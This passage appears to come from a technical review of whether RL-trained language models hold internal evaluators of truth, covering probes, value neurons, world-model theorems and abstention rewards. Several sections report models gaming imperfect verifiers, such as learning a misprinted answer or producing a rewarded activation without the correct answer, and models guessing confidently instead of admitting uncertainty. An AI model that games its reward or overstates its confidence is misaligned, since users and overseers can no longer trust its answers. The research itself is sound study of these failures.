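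A deeper problem is that these values measure reward, not truth. With the misprinted key, the best policy would encode a value of 1 for 398. Fitting the identity to a model also doesn't show that the model learned from a reward. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates a result by Rafailov and colleagues that any language model can be seen as optimal in this sense "under some reward". For example, a policy that picks answers uniformly at random is optimal for a reward that scores all answers equally. So the identity reveals an evaluator of truth only if there is independent evidence that the policy is close to optimal for a reward that tracks the truth.

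Real policies satisfy the identity only approximately, because training stops long before the optimum, clipping limits each update, and all questions share one set of parameters. Many RLVR runs also use neither an entropy bonus nor a drift penalty. The optimal policy then gives a best answer every time, and its probabilities don't show how much worse the alternatives are. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same limit, in which the smooth maximum in V(s) approaches an ordinary maximum as rewards grow relative to the temperature.

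At best, then, the identity lets us recover an evaluator of reward that ranks answers to the same question. It doesn't show that the policy uses an evaluator. The policy's output probabilities do determine what it says, but if that made them an evaluator, every accurate policy would have one by definition, and there would be no point in asking whether accuracy requires one. The question is only worth asking if an evaluator is something that could change while the policy's ability to propose answers stayed the same.

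### World models in general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) derives a result about an agent's knowledge from its competence alone, whatever its architecture or training. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the probabilities that govern it never change. The agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. It receives a goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times that of the best possible agent, where d is the maximum failure rate.

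For any such agent that acts deterministically, an outsider can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)))

For P = 0.7 and d = 0.2, the error is at most 0.23 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101, and 0.02 when n is 1,001. So an agent that handles long sequences of subgoals must encode an accurate model of its environment even if it often fails.

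The method works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The questioner gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pulls, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. When k is 6, the best agent presses blue, because the probability of more than six openings is 65%. When k is 7, it presses red, because the probability of at most seven openings is 62%. From the switch between 6 and 7, the questioner can infer that the door's probability of opening is roughly 0.7, although the agent has never stated a probability.

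Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n, so the result seems to depend more on the agents' average competence than on guaranteed competence at every goal.

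*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the state. This brings it closer to language models, which sample their outputs. For random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent could otherwise meet the requirement by guessing. In the example of the red and blue buttons, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin and then carries out its choice perfectly succeeds half the time. This is at least half as often as the best agent succeeds, but the coin-tossing agent's choice reveals nothing about the door.

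Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the same purpose, is much weaker. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that a regulator that minimises its environment's entropy must act deterministically. A device that does the same thing in every state would meet this condition, but few people would call it a model.

The world-model theorem does not show that a truthful policy contains an evaluator. A model of an environment predicts what will happen after an action, not whether a sentence is true. For a policy trained against a verifier, the most relevant part of the environment is the verifier. With the misprinted key, an accurate world model predicts that 398 will earn a reward, and a world model trained on human approval predicts which falsehoods people will accept. A world model could still help a policy track the truth if the environment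 includes measurements, experiments or tools whose results depend on the facts.

The assumptions also poorly describe how a model writes an answer. A model that writes text cannot return to an earlier, shorter text, so it cannot reach every state from every other. The effect of each action is also trivial to predict, since the chosen token is added to the end of the text. And most RLVR policies pursue one goal, a correct final answer, whereas the proof requires an agent that responds competently to many goals.

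That last requirement is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which only has to achieve goals at the next step need not encode a world model. They construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the environment's probabilities are, so its behaviour carries no information about them. Training that rewards an immediate answer to a fixed kind of question may therefore create little pressure to learn how the world works.

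Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a world model can be recovered from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. To recover the model, an outsider has to choose the bets, collect the responses and calculate the probabilities.

### Selection and perception in evolution

Biologists and philosophers have debated a similar question for much longer, because natural selection also keeps what works without specifying how to do it. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in essays of 1960 and 1974 that evolution often produces inner selectors, which he called *vicarious selectors*, that stand in for selection by the environment. For example, an animal that sees a cliff can avoid walking off it, so vision rules out a dangerous movement that the environment would otherwise have eliminated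 by killing the animal.

A vicarious selector is an evaluator that the animal uses, because the animal's behaviour depends on the selector's output. AlphaGo Zero's estimate of the eventual winner is an artificial example. Campbell explains why inner selectors are useful when trials are dangerous or wasteful, but he does not show that successful selection always creates them. A plant can be well adapted to flower when the days lengthen without comparing alternatives. An inner selector can also be wrong when its output differs from the result of the direct trial it replaces. Sweetness usually indicates energy, but saccharin tastes sweet and provides none.

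The *fitness-beats-truth* theorem, published by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman, Singh and Fields in 2021, addresses whether selection favours accurate representations at all. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) summarises the theorem as a comparison of two kinds of animal in a series of competitive encounters. Truth-first animals use their senses to work out the most likely state of the world and then act on it, while fitness-first animals use theirs only to maximise their expected payoff. In the model, the fitness-first animals drive the truth-first ones to extinction, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that all species are fitness-first.

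For example, suppose one territory has a 60% chance of containing five units of food and a 40% chance of containing none, while a second certainly contains four. The truth-first animal assumes the first territory contains five units, its most likely state, and goes there because five is more than four. The fitness-first animal compares the expected amounts, three and four, and chooses the second territory.

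The truth-first animal loses here because it discards its uncertainty. If it kept an accurate probability for each state, it could calculate the same expected amounts and choose equally well. The theorem is therefore good evidence against acting on a single best guess, but much weaker evidence against accurate representation in general. *$n$ Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) describes the fitness-first strategy as also being a form of Bayesian estimation. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the result is circular, since evolution favours whatever improves fitness, and that it does not explain how an organism would find the features that matter for fitness. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* objects that animals that navigate by sight need an accurate internal model of space, so in their case fitness depends on truth.

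The fitness-first strategy assumes a fixed way of perceiving the world and a fixed fitness function. In the reply most relevant to trained models, Berke, Walter-Terrill, Jara-Ettinger and Scholl (2022) used evolutionary simulations to argue that an inflexible perceptual system has to produce accurate representations if it serves flexible goals. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) cites their paper.

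An animal that always needs a moderate amount of water can do well with eyes that signal only "good" for a medium-sized pool and "bad" for a small or large one. This code fails if the animal sometimes needs a large pool to bathe in and at other times a small one to wade across, because "bad" now covers both the pool it wants and the one it should avoid. A code that preserves the pool's size works for every goal. The argument depends on perception staying fixed while goals change, since an animal that could retune its eyes for each purpose would not need an accurate general code.

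Richens and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since an agent needs a model of its environment to be competent at many long goals, but not at immediate ones. Applied to training, this suggests that a narrow reward should preserve only the distinctions that earn reward, whereas training on a wide variety of tasks should favour a more accurate general model. This is an analogy, and gradient descent differs from evolution in many ways. The theorem also gives no reason for pessimism when the verifier is accurate, because only true answers then earn a reward. Fitness and truth diverge only where the verifier makes mistakes.

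Even the most favorable reading of this debate supports only the claim that a model represents the world accurately, not that it evaluates its own outputs. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, for example, relied much less on its own estimates after RLHF.

### Correct answers without evaluation

A lookup table is the simplest example of a system that produces correct output without using an evaluator. A table with the product of every pair of two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries. It returns 408 for 17 × 24 and 425 for 17 × 25, so it passes the truth-tracking test of whether the answer stays correct when the problem changes. It does not compare candidate answers or estimate whether an entry is right. A person can still derive an evaluator from the table by checking whether a proposed answer matches the entry.

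Defenders of inner evaluators can reply that someone had to calculate the table's entries, so the evaluation took place earlier. That is true, as it is for the chess network that learned from Stockfish's judgments, but in both cases the evaluator is outside the finished system, which is the point of the objection. Defenders can also reply that a table could never cover an open-ended task. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, far too many to store, so any system that multiplies them reliably must do something more general than look up answers.

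Reliably true output requires a reliable procedure, but a procedure such as long multiplication can be reliable without assessing its results. Kalai and colleagues report a comparable case in letter counting. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably by spelling out the word and noting whether each letter is a D. Each step classifies a letter, but the count does not depend on judging whether the final answer is likely to be correct.

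Reliability alone therefore leaves the matter open. Two more specific kinds of behaviour do imply a used evaluator, although it may be very simple.

Choosing well among candidates can be a sign of an inner evaluator. Suppose a model writes down eight answers to a problem, a quarter of which are right on average, and then reports a right one 60% of the time. A choice unrelated to correctness would succeed only 25% of the time, so something in the model must both vary with correctness and influence the choice. That could just be a count of which answer came up most often. An investigator also has to rule out fixed rules, such as always reporting the last candidate, which can do well without any evaluation if later attempts tend to be better.

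The other is abstaining at the right times. If the model that knows 80% of birthdays says "I don't know" to a random fifth of the questions, 80% of the dates it gives will still be right. If it abstains for exactly the people whose birthdays it doesn't know, every date it gives will be right. This improvement is possible only if some internal state separates the two groups and affects the output. By this standard, even Kalai and colleagues' database contains a minimal evaluator, because it checks whether it has an entry before it answers. The check assesses the question rather than a proposed answer, so it would not catch a wrong entry. Whether training encourages a model to use such a separation then depends on whether it rewards abstaining.

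Neither behaviour shows what the evaluator is or how widely it works. Conversely, a researcher may find a signal of correctness in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed without affecting the engine. To show that the model uses the signal, an experimenter has to change the signal while keeping the proposed answers the same, and check whether this changes which answers the model accepts, revises or withholds.

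## Looking for an evaluator inside a trained model

Researchers look for an internal evaluator in a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while it reads and writes text. They can fairly easily find activations that differ between correct and wrong outputs, but it is much harder to show that the difference concerns the answer itself, that the model uses it, and that it corresponds to truth rather than expected reward.

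### The procedure

An investigation usually starts with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The researcher collects the model's outputs on many problems, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, labels each output correct or wrong, and trains the probe to predict the label. A common measure is the *AUC*, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

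A high AUC shows that an observer outside the model can recover information about correctness. But the probe may rely on anything correlated with correctness, such as the length of the question. If the outputs come from many problems, it may only separate easy problems from hard ones. To choose between 408 and 398, it would have to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same problem.

Next, the researcher tests the probe on new tasks. If it still works, it is less likely to have learned a quirk of one dataset. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may represent correctness differently for different subjects.

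An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe found. The researcher sets some activations to zero, or adds a chosen pattern to them, and observes the output. If the model's behaviour changes, those activations matter, but they may help calculate the answer rather than evaluate it. Ideally, the intervention changes only the model's verdict on the proposed answer, not the answer itself.

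Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning can show whether training created the signal. The researcher has to fit a new probe to each version, since training may move a signal without strengthening it. Comparing two unrelated models gives much weaker evidence, because they differ in many other ways.

### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues carried out most of these steps. Their probe is a two-layer network that reads the activations of one layer and predicts the final reward. They trained it to make its prediction at each token match its prediction at the next, and its last prediction match the actual reward. They then removed the probe's inputs with the smallest weights, and its AUC hardly fell even with less than 1% of the inputs left. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*, where a neuron is one coordinate of the layer's activations.

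The probe can predict success before the model has written any of its answer, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, and asking the model for its confidence gave 0.52. Each of the probe's results uses the number of value neurons that worked best, which favours the method. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. On a different set of mathematical problems, the probe's AUC at the end of the response was mostly above 0.8.

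The early prediction estimates how likely this model is to solve this problem, not whether a particular answer is correct. All eight samples for 17 × 24 start from the same prompt and therefore the same activations, so the probe gives the same score to a sample that later produces 408 and one that later produces 398. That score could help a model decide when to abstain, but not which answer to give.

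To test whether the neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo to zero. The model is Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLVR, and it solved 75.2% of MATH-500 when intact. One control zeroed neurons identified by a probe trained to predict the next token, and another zeroed the neurons ranked most important by Wanda, a method for finding unimportant parts of a network.

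| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Wanda's top neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The damage in layer 2 was also selective. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC, a set of science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

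These large effects show that the model needs these neurons for reasoning, but not that it needs them to evaluate anything. The neurons sit in early layers, so zeroing them disturbs every later layer, and a model that can no longer multiply will fail even if it can still judge its work.

The contrast with factual recall may also have a simpler cause. Suppose the damage adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at every token. A 700-token solution would then avoid a fatal mistake about half the time, and a five-token name 99.5% of the time. Comparing long and short answers on both kinds of task would test this.

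Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and name two confounds. Probes trained on different sets of outputs might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. Some of their controls address the second confound. Zeroing coordinates with massive activations left accuracy at 76.0%, and zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between activations, lowered it to 65.8%. Zeroing value neurons in the same layer lowered it to 37.0%. They credit an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson with helping them understand the results better, but leave both confounds to future work.

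### Signals that an outsider uses

A second probe in the same study predicts how much each paragraph of a solution changed the model's chance of success. To measure the actual change, the researchers had the model finish the solution several times from the start of the paragraph and several times from its end, then compared the success rates. If the chance of solving 17 × 24 is 25% before the model writes "17 × 20 = 340" and 85% after, the paragraph's score is about +0.6. Xu and colleagues call the neurons that predict this change *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. Even though they kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged only 0.28 across the layers of one model.

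Even a weak signal can be useful for search. When a model wrote four candidate continuations at each paragraph and a search program kept the one the probe scored highest, accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 72.3% across three models. Picking at random gave 66.1%, and asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct gave 67.3%. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the signal when it writes without the search program.

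A linear probe can also replace the critic in training. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) train one to predict the baseline from the policy's activations and the uncertainty of its predictions. They sample two outputs for each problem and predict each output's baseline using the activations from the other, so no output affects its own baseline.

In preliminary tests on four models, this probe predicted rewards about as well as a separate critic the size of the policy, and often better. So a capable policy already contains much of what a critic has to learn. But Choi and colleagues train the probe to predict the average reward of *other* outputs to the same problem. For 17 × 24, the ideal prediction is 0.25 whether the output it reads ends in 408 or 398. They note that the probe learns the value of the prompt and does not verify the policy's reasoning.

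A signal that predicts correctness may stop doing so once training rewards it. The forum post *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* reports an experiment that used a direction in the activations of Qwen3.5-4B as a reward. The direction correlated with correctness at 0.51 before training, but using it as a reward did harm, and accuracy ended 11 points below that of a run rewarded with related features from a later layer. This is weak evidence because the experiment had one random seed and 100 test questions. The result fits the pattern of exploitable errors in verifiers, since a policy can learn to produce the activation without the correct answer.

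### Whether reinforcement learning creates the signal

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim about the effect of training. Its method subtracts a model's activations at the start of its reasoning from those at the end. It averages these differences separately over 10,000 correct solutions and 10,000 wrong ones, then labels a new solution by which average is closer to that solution's own difference. The table compares the method's Youden index J, calculated from the published error rates, with that of GPT-4o reading only the part of each solution after the reasoning.

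| Solutions from | Test | J, CLUE | J, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

These figures mix easy and hard problems. A better test is whether the method can pick a correct solution from 64 attempts at the same problem. For Nemotron-1.5B on AIME 2024, the top-ranked solution was correct 66.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a random one and 56.7% for a majority vote. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Polaris-4B's top-ranked solution was correct 52.5% of the time, slightly worse than a random one at 55.2%. The averages came from mathematics, so the signal seems partly specific to that subject.

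Liang, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning produces clearly separate clusters for right and wrong reasoning, and that supervised training mostly does not. They attribute this to supervised training using only correct solutions, whereas reinforcement learning also penalises wrong ones. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They compared two models trained by reinforcement learning with two trained by supervision or distillation, rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The main differences are also small. Nemotron's activations raised another model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 80.0%, which is one problem out of 30. The separation also appeared in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, although that model learned its reasoning by distillation.

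*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) reports a similar contrast using a different measure. The measure is how far activations move from one token to the next, with most weight given to the layers that change most within each token. In five reasoning models, correct solutions generally showed more movement than wrong ones, especially in mathematics. The gap was small and inconsistent in two models not trained for extended reasoning, one of which specialises in mathematics. This study also compares different models.

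Response length complicates both studies, because reasoning models tend to write more when they are failing. Furuya and Tanimura found that the number of tokens predicted correctness about as well as several more elaborate measures. Their own measure still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length from one model, so length does not fully explain its success. CLUE does not include length among its baselines.

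Correct solutions may also have similar activations simply because they share an answer. *Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a model's last-layer activations were across correct solutions to the same problem. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity was about 0.4 during the reasoning, 0.84 just before the final answer and above 0.9 within it. If the correct answer is 408, samples that all end in the wrong answer 398 would presumably converge too. A tight cluster near the final answer may therefore represent "the answer is 408" rather than "this answer is correct". Shared answers cannot explain CLUE's averages, which pool thousands of problems with different answers, but they matter for anyone who looks for clusters within one problem.

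The most direct comparison of one model before and after RLVR suggests that value neurons originate before that training. Xu and colleagues identified the top 1% of value neurons in Qwen2.5-7B and in two models derived from it by different RLVR procedures. According to the published overlap figures, the original model shares about 44% of these neurons with the first trained model and 45% with the second, whereas chance would give about 1%. The two trained models share only 38% with each other. Value neurons also appear in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, neither of which was trained with RLVR.

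Reinforcement learning therefore probably inherits much of the signal from earlier training. The overlap measures where the neurons are, not how well they predict, so reinforcement learning may still strengthen the signal. To measure a change in strength, a researcher would have to give the model the same written solutions before and after reinforcement learning and fit a new probe each time.

### Judging answers and judging reasoning

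A model's explicit judgments of its own work can change differently from its activations. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) starts from one supervised version of Qwen3-4B and trains it further with RLVR in several subjects, which allows a comparison before and after RLVR. Each model judged its own solutions twice, once seeing only the final answer and once seeing the full reasoning. The scores are averages over mathematics, instruction following, programming and science.

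| Training after supervision | Judging from the answer | Judging from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Programming | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Multi-turn tool use | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five mixed | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Models that were better at generation tended to be better at judging answers (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging reasoning (−0.53). Training on tool use was the exception and improved both kinds of judging. The paper suggests that tool use may teach an agent to monitor a sequence of steps, because the agent has to react to the result of each one.

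Some of the improvement in judging answers may come from the policy's greater accuracy. If the score is the share of verdicts that are right, a judge that accepts everything will score higher as the policy becomes more accurate. On AIME 2024, such a judge would score 56.0 on the supervised model's solutions and 81.2 on those of the model trained on all five subjects. The actual scores were 72.9 and 86.7, so the advantage over accepting everything shrank from 16.9 points to 5.5. Reporting J would have avoided this problem.

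The decline in judging reasoning is harder to dismiss, because blind acceptance would have raised those scores. On instruction following, the model trained on all five subjects was right 93.5% of the time but scored 27.5 when it judged its own reasoning. On the same assumption, it must have rejected at least 70% of its correct outputs. The paper's explanation is that a judge who reads a sound plan overlooks mistakes in carrying it out. That would produce false acceptances, but only 6.5% of the outputs were wrong, so false acceptances could have lowered the score by at most 6.5 points. There must be another cause, possibly in how the model responds when asked to judge.

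### Small systems with a better-understood mechanism

Researchers have traced what an internal signal does in smaller systems. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. The agent learned from reward alone, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game.

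The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a map of the agent's plan. Over several rounds of internal computation, the routes on the map grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some cases the map first showed a promising route that would have failed, and later showed one that worked instead.

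Bush and colleagues then added the probes' patterns to the activations to write a different route into the map, and the agent tended to follow it. The plan therefore influences the agent's moves. During training, the plan also emerged at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute. These results are good evidence that selection by reward can produce an internal search in which the agent forms and discards alternatives before it acts. It is less clear how the agent discards a bad route.

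*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines a language model trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 17, 24 and 8 can reach 400 with 17 × 24 − 8. The trained model writes its attempts in a regular format and marks each one as a failure or a success, so it is easy to find where it judges an attempt.

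The researchers found weights that promote words such as "success" and "incorrect". They also found attention heads (components that copy information from earlier text) that connect the result of an attempt back to the target in the prompt. Switching off as few as three of these heads disabled the model's self-verification. This is close to the ideal intervention, because the attempt is already written and only the model's verdict on it changes. The base model contained similar components before reinforcement learning, which again suggests that the training made use of what was already there.

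This is an inner evaluator in the full sense, but a narrow one, because it compares a result with a target that the prompt supplies. If the target is 400, it would reject the correct solution 17 × 24 − 8 if the model miscalculated it as 390, and accept a wrong expression if the model miscalculated it as 400. A model asked only for 17 × 24 has no target, so the same mechanism could not distinguish the correct answer, 408, from 398.

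### Belief, truth and expected reward

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal signal resembles a belief:

- *Accuracy*: the signal is mostly right about matters on which the model should be competent.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts fit together. If it rates "17 × 24 is 408" as true, it rates "17 × 24 is not 408" as false.
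- *Uniformity*: the same signal works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the signal affects what the model does.

None of the systems has passed all four.

| Signal | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | Modest before the answer, better after it | Not tested | Partial, across several benchmarks | Needed for reasoning, perhaps not as an evaluator |
| CLUE's averages | Good on competition mathematics | Not tested | Weak outside mathematics | Not tested |
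| Sokoban plan | Predicts the agent's later moves | Not tested with negations | One game | Shown by intervention |
| Countdown check | Good when the arithmetic is right | Not tested with negations | Mainly one task | Shown by intervention |

The criterion of use is necessary because a model can contain an accurate estimate and not use it, as was mostly true of the shopping assistant trained for user satisfaction. In the table, evidence of use is clearest for signals in narrow systems whose tasks define success, and weakest for signals in more general models.

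Even a signal that met all four criteria on ordinary benchmarks might represent expected reward rather than truth. Value neurons are, by design, the neurons that best predict reward. In all these experiments, the verifier was accurate enough that truth and reward almost always coincided, so a probe could not distinguish them.

A researcher could test whether an internal signal follows truth or reward by training a policy with a verifier whose errors are known. One verifier in Egashira and colleagues' experiments accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one, so it would accept 398 for 17 × 24, which is 408. After training, the researcher would fit a probe only to exactly correct answers and to answers more than 10% off, where truth and reward agree, and then apply it to 398. A score close to that of 408 would suggest that the signal follows reward, while a score close to that of a wildly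 wrong answer would suggest that it follows truth. None of the studies described here includes this experiment.

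## Training a model to check itself and admit uncertainty

A signal of correctness in a model's activations does not help users if the model answers every question regardless. The usual RLVR reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, does not encourage abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

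GRPO discourages abstaining when abstentions earn the same reward as wrong answers. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 eight times and gives two right answers, four wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". The wrong answers and the abstentions each have an advantage of −0.58, so training makes both less likely.

### Confident error after reinforcement learning

The best-known example is two OpenAI reasoning models from April 2025, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* compares them with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. In the results, which Willison (2025) reproduces, o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%, o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, and o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%. If these are all shares of the full set of questions, o1 abstained on 37% and o3 on only 8%. Compared with o1, o3's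 share of right answers rose by 12 points and its share of wrong answers by 17.

These figures are now out of date, and they do not isolate the effect of the reward. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the whole series, including o1, and the models may differ in many other ways (OpenAI, 2025).

Experiments on a single model are more informative. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave wrong answers and abstentions the same reward. When the model had no documents to consult, training raised its right answers from 30.6% to 35.3% and its wrong ones from 48.1% to 64.5%. Abstentions almost disappeared. (The rewards were +1 and −1, but GRPO's normalisation makes these equivalent to 1 and 0.)

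In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence a model stated in its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. With the usual reward, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six unfamiliar benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed, but the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence, rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model was right 53.9% of the time on these benchmarks, so it would have had the same error if it had always claimed to be certain.

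Warnings in the prompt do little to make models admit uncertainty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models still typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, though newer models may respond better.

### Rewarding abstention

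A small change to the reward removes the incentive to guess. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, answering pays above 50% confidence, and with λ = 3 it pays above 75%. For the eight replies to 17 × 24, the advantages become:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
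|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 3 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |

Right answers still have the highest advantage, so the model keeps learning to solve the problem. With λ = 1, GRPO reinforces abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group and discourages it when they do not.

Wei and colleagues used λ = 1. The table shows their results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

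| Documents | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No | Same for wrong and abstaining | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| No | +1, 0, −1 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Yes | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Yes | Same for wrong and abstaining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | +1, 0, −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model with documents also abstained on 84.5% of the difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly. Abstaining when an answer would probably be wrong implies an inner evaluator, though perhaps one that judges only the question.

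Although the training used only CRAG, much of the improvement carried over to other tasks. With documents, wrong answers on HotpotQA fell from 49.0% to 14.9%, while right answers rose from 44.6% to 52.3%. On GSM8K, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. But on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions, the model answered 15.0% correctly and 15.9% incorrectly. A model that answered only when its chance of success was above 50% would be right on more than half of its attempts, so this one was still somewhat overconfident.

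Supervised training transferred much worse. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed 256 times. On GSM8K, that model abstained on 91.3% of problems and solved 2.4%.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues gave abstentions a reward of +0.5, which raised the threshold for answering to 75%. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale or zero point of the rewards, so rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers are equivalent to 1, 0 and −3. Wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, and right ones from 56.6% to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues prefer the original reward because they count one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer. If a wrong answer cancels three right ones, the model with the 75% threshold scores higher, at 3.1 compared with −1.6.

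Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult MATH problems with several values of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. With λ = 0, the model gave 11.4% wrong answers and almost never abstained. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25%, and right answers fell by only one percentage point. With λ = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.4% of attempts and right answers fell by about 26 points. Roughly three-quarters of the answers it withheld would have been right, which is consistent with a 91% confidence threshold for answering.

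A very high penalty can stop a model from learning. On logic puzzles, a model trained with λ = 20 ended up abstaining on everything, which left nothing to reinforce. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles reached 97% around step 80 before falling back to 10%.

The trainer also has to choose the penalty in advance. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with varying penalties stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. A developer can instead keep several models and query them from the most cautious to the least until one answers. On MATH, this reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 queries per question, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 samples.

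### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also state a probability q that its answer is right and leave the user to decide whether to rely on it. Damani and colleagues use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out to

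p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of success. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.24 if it states 95%. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², which is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right.

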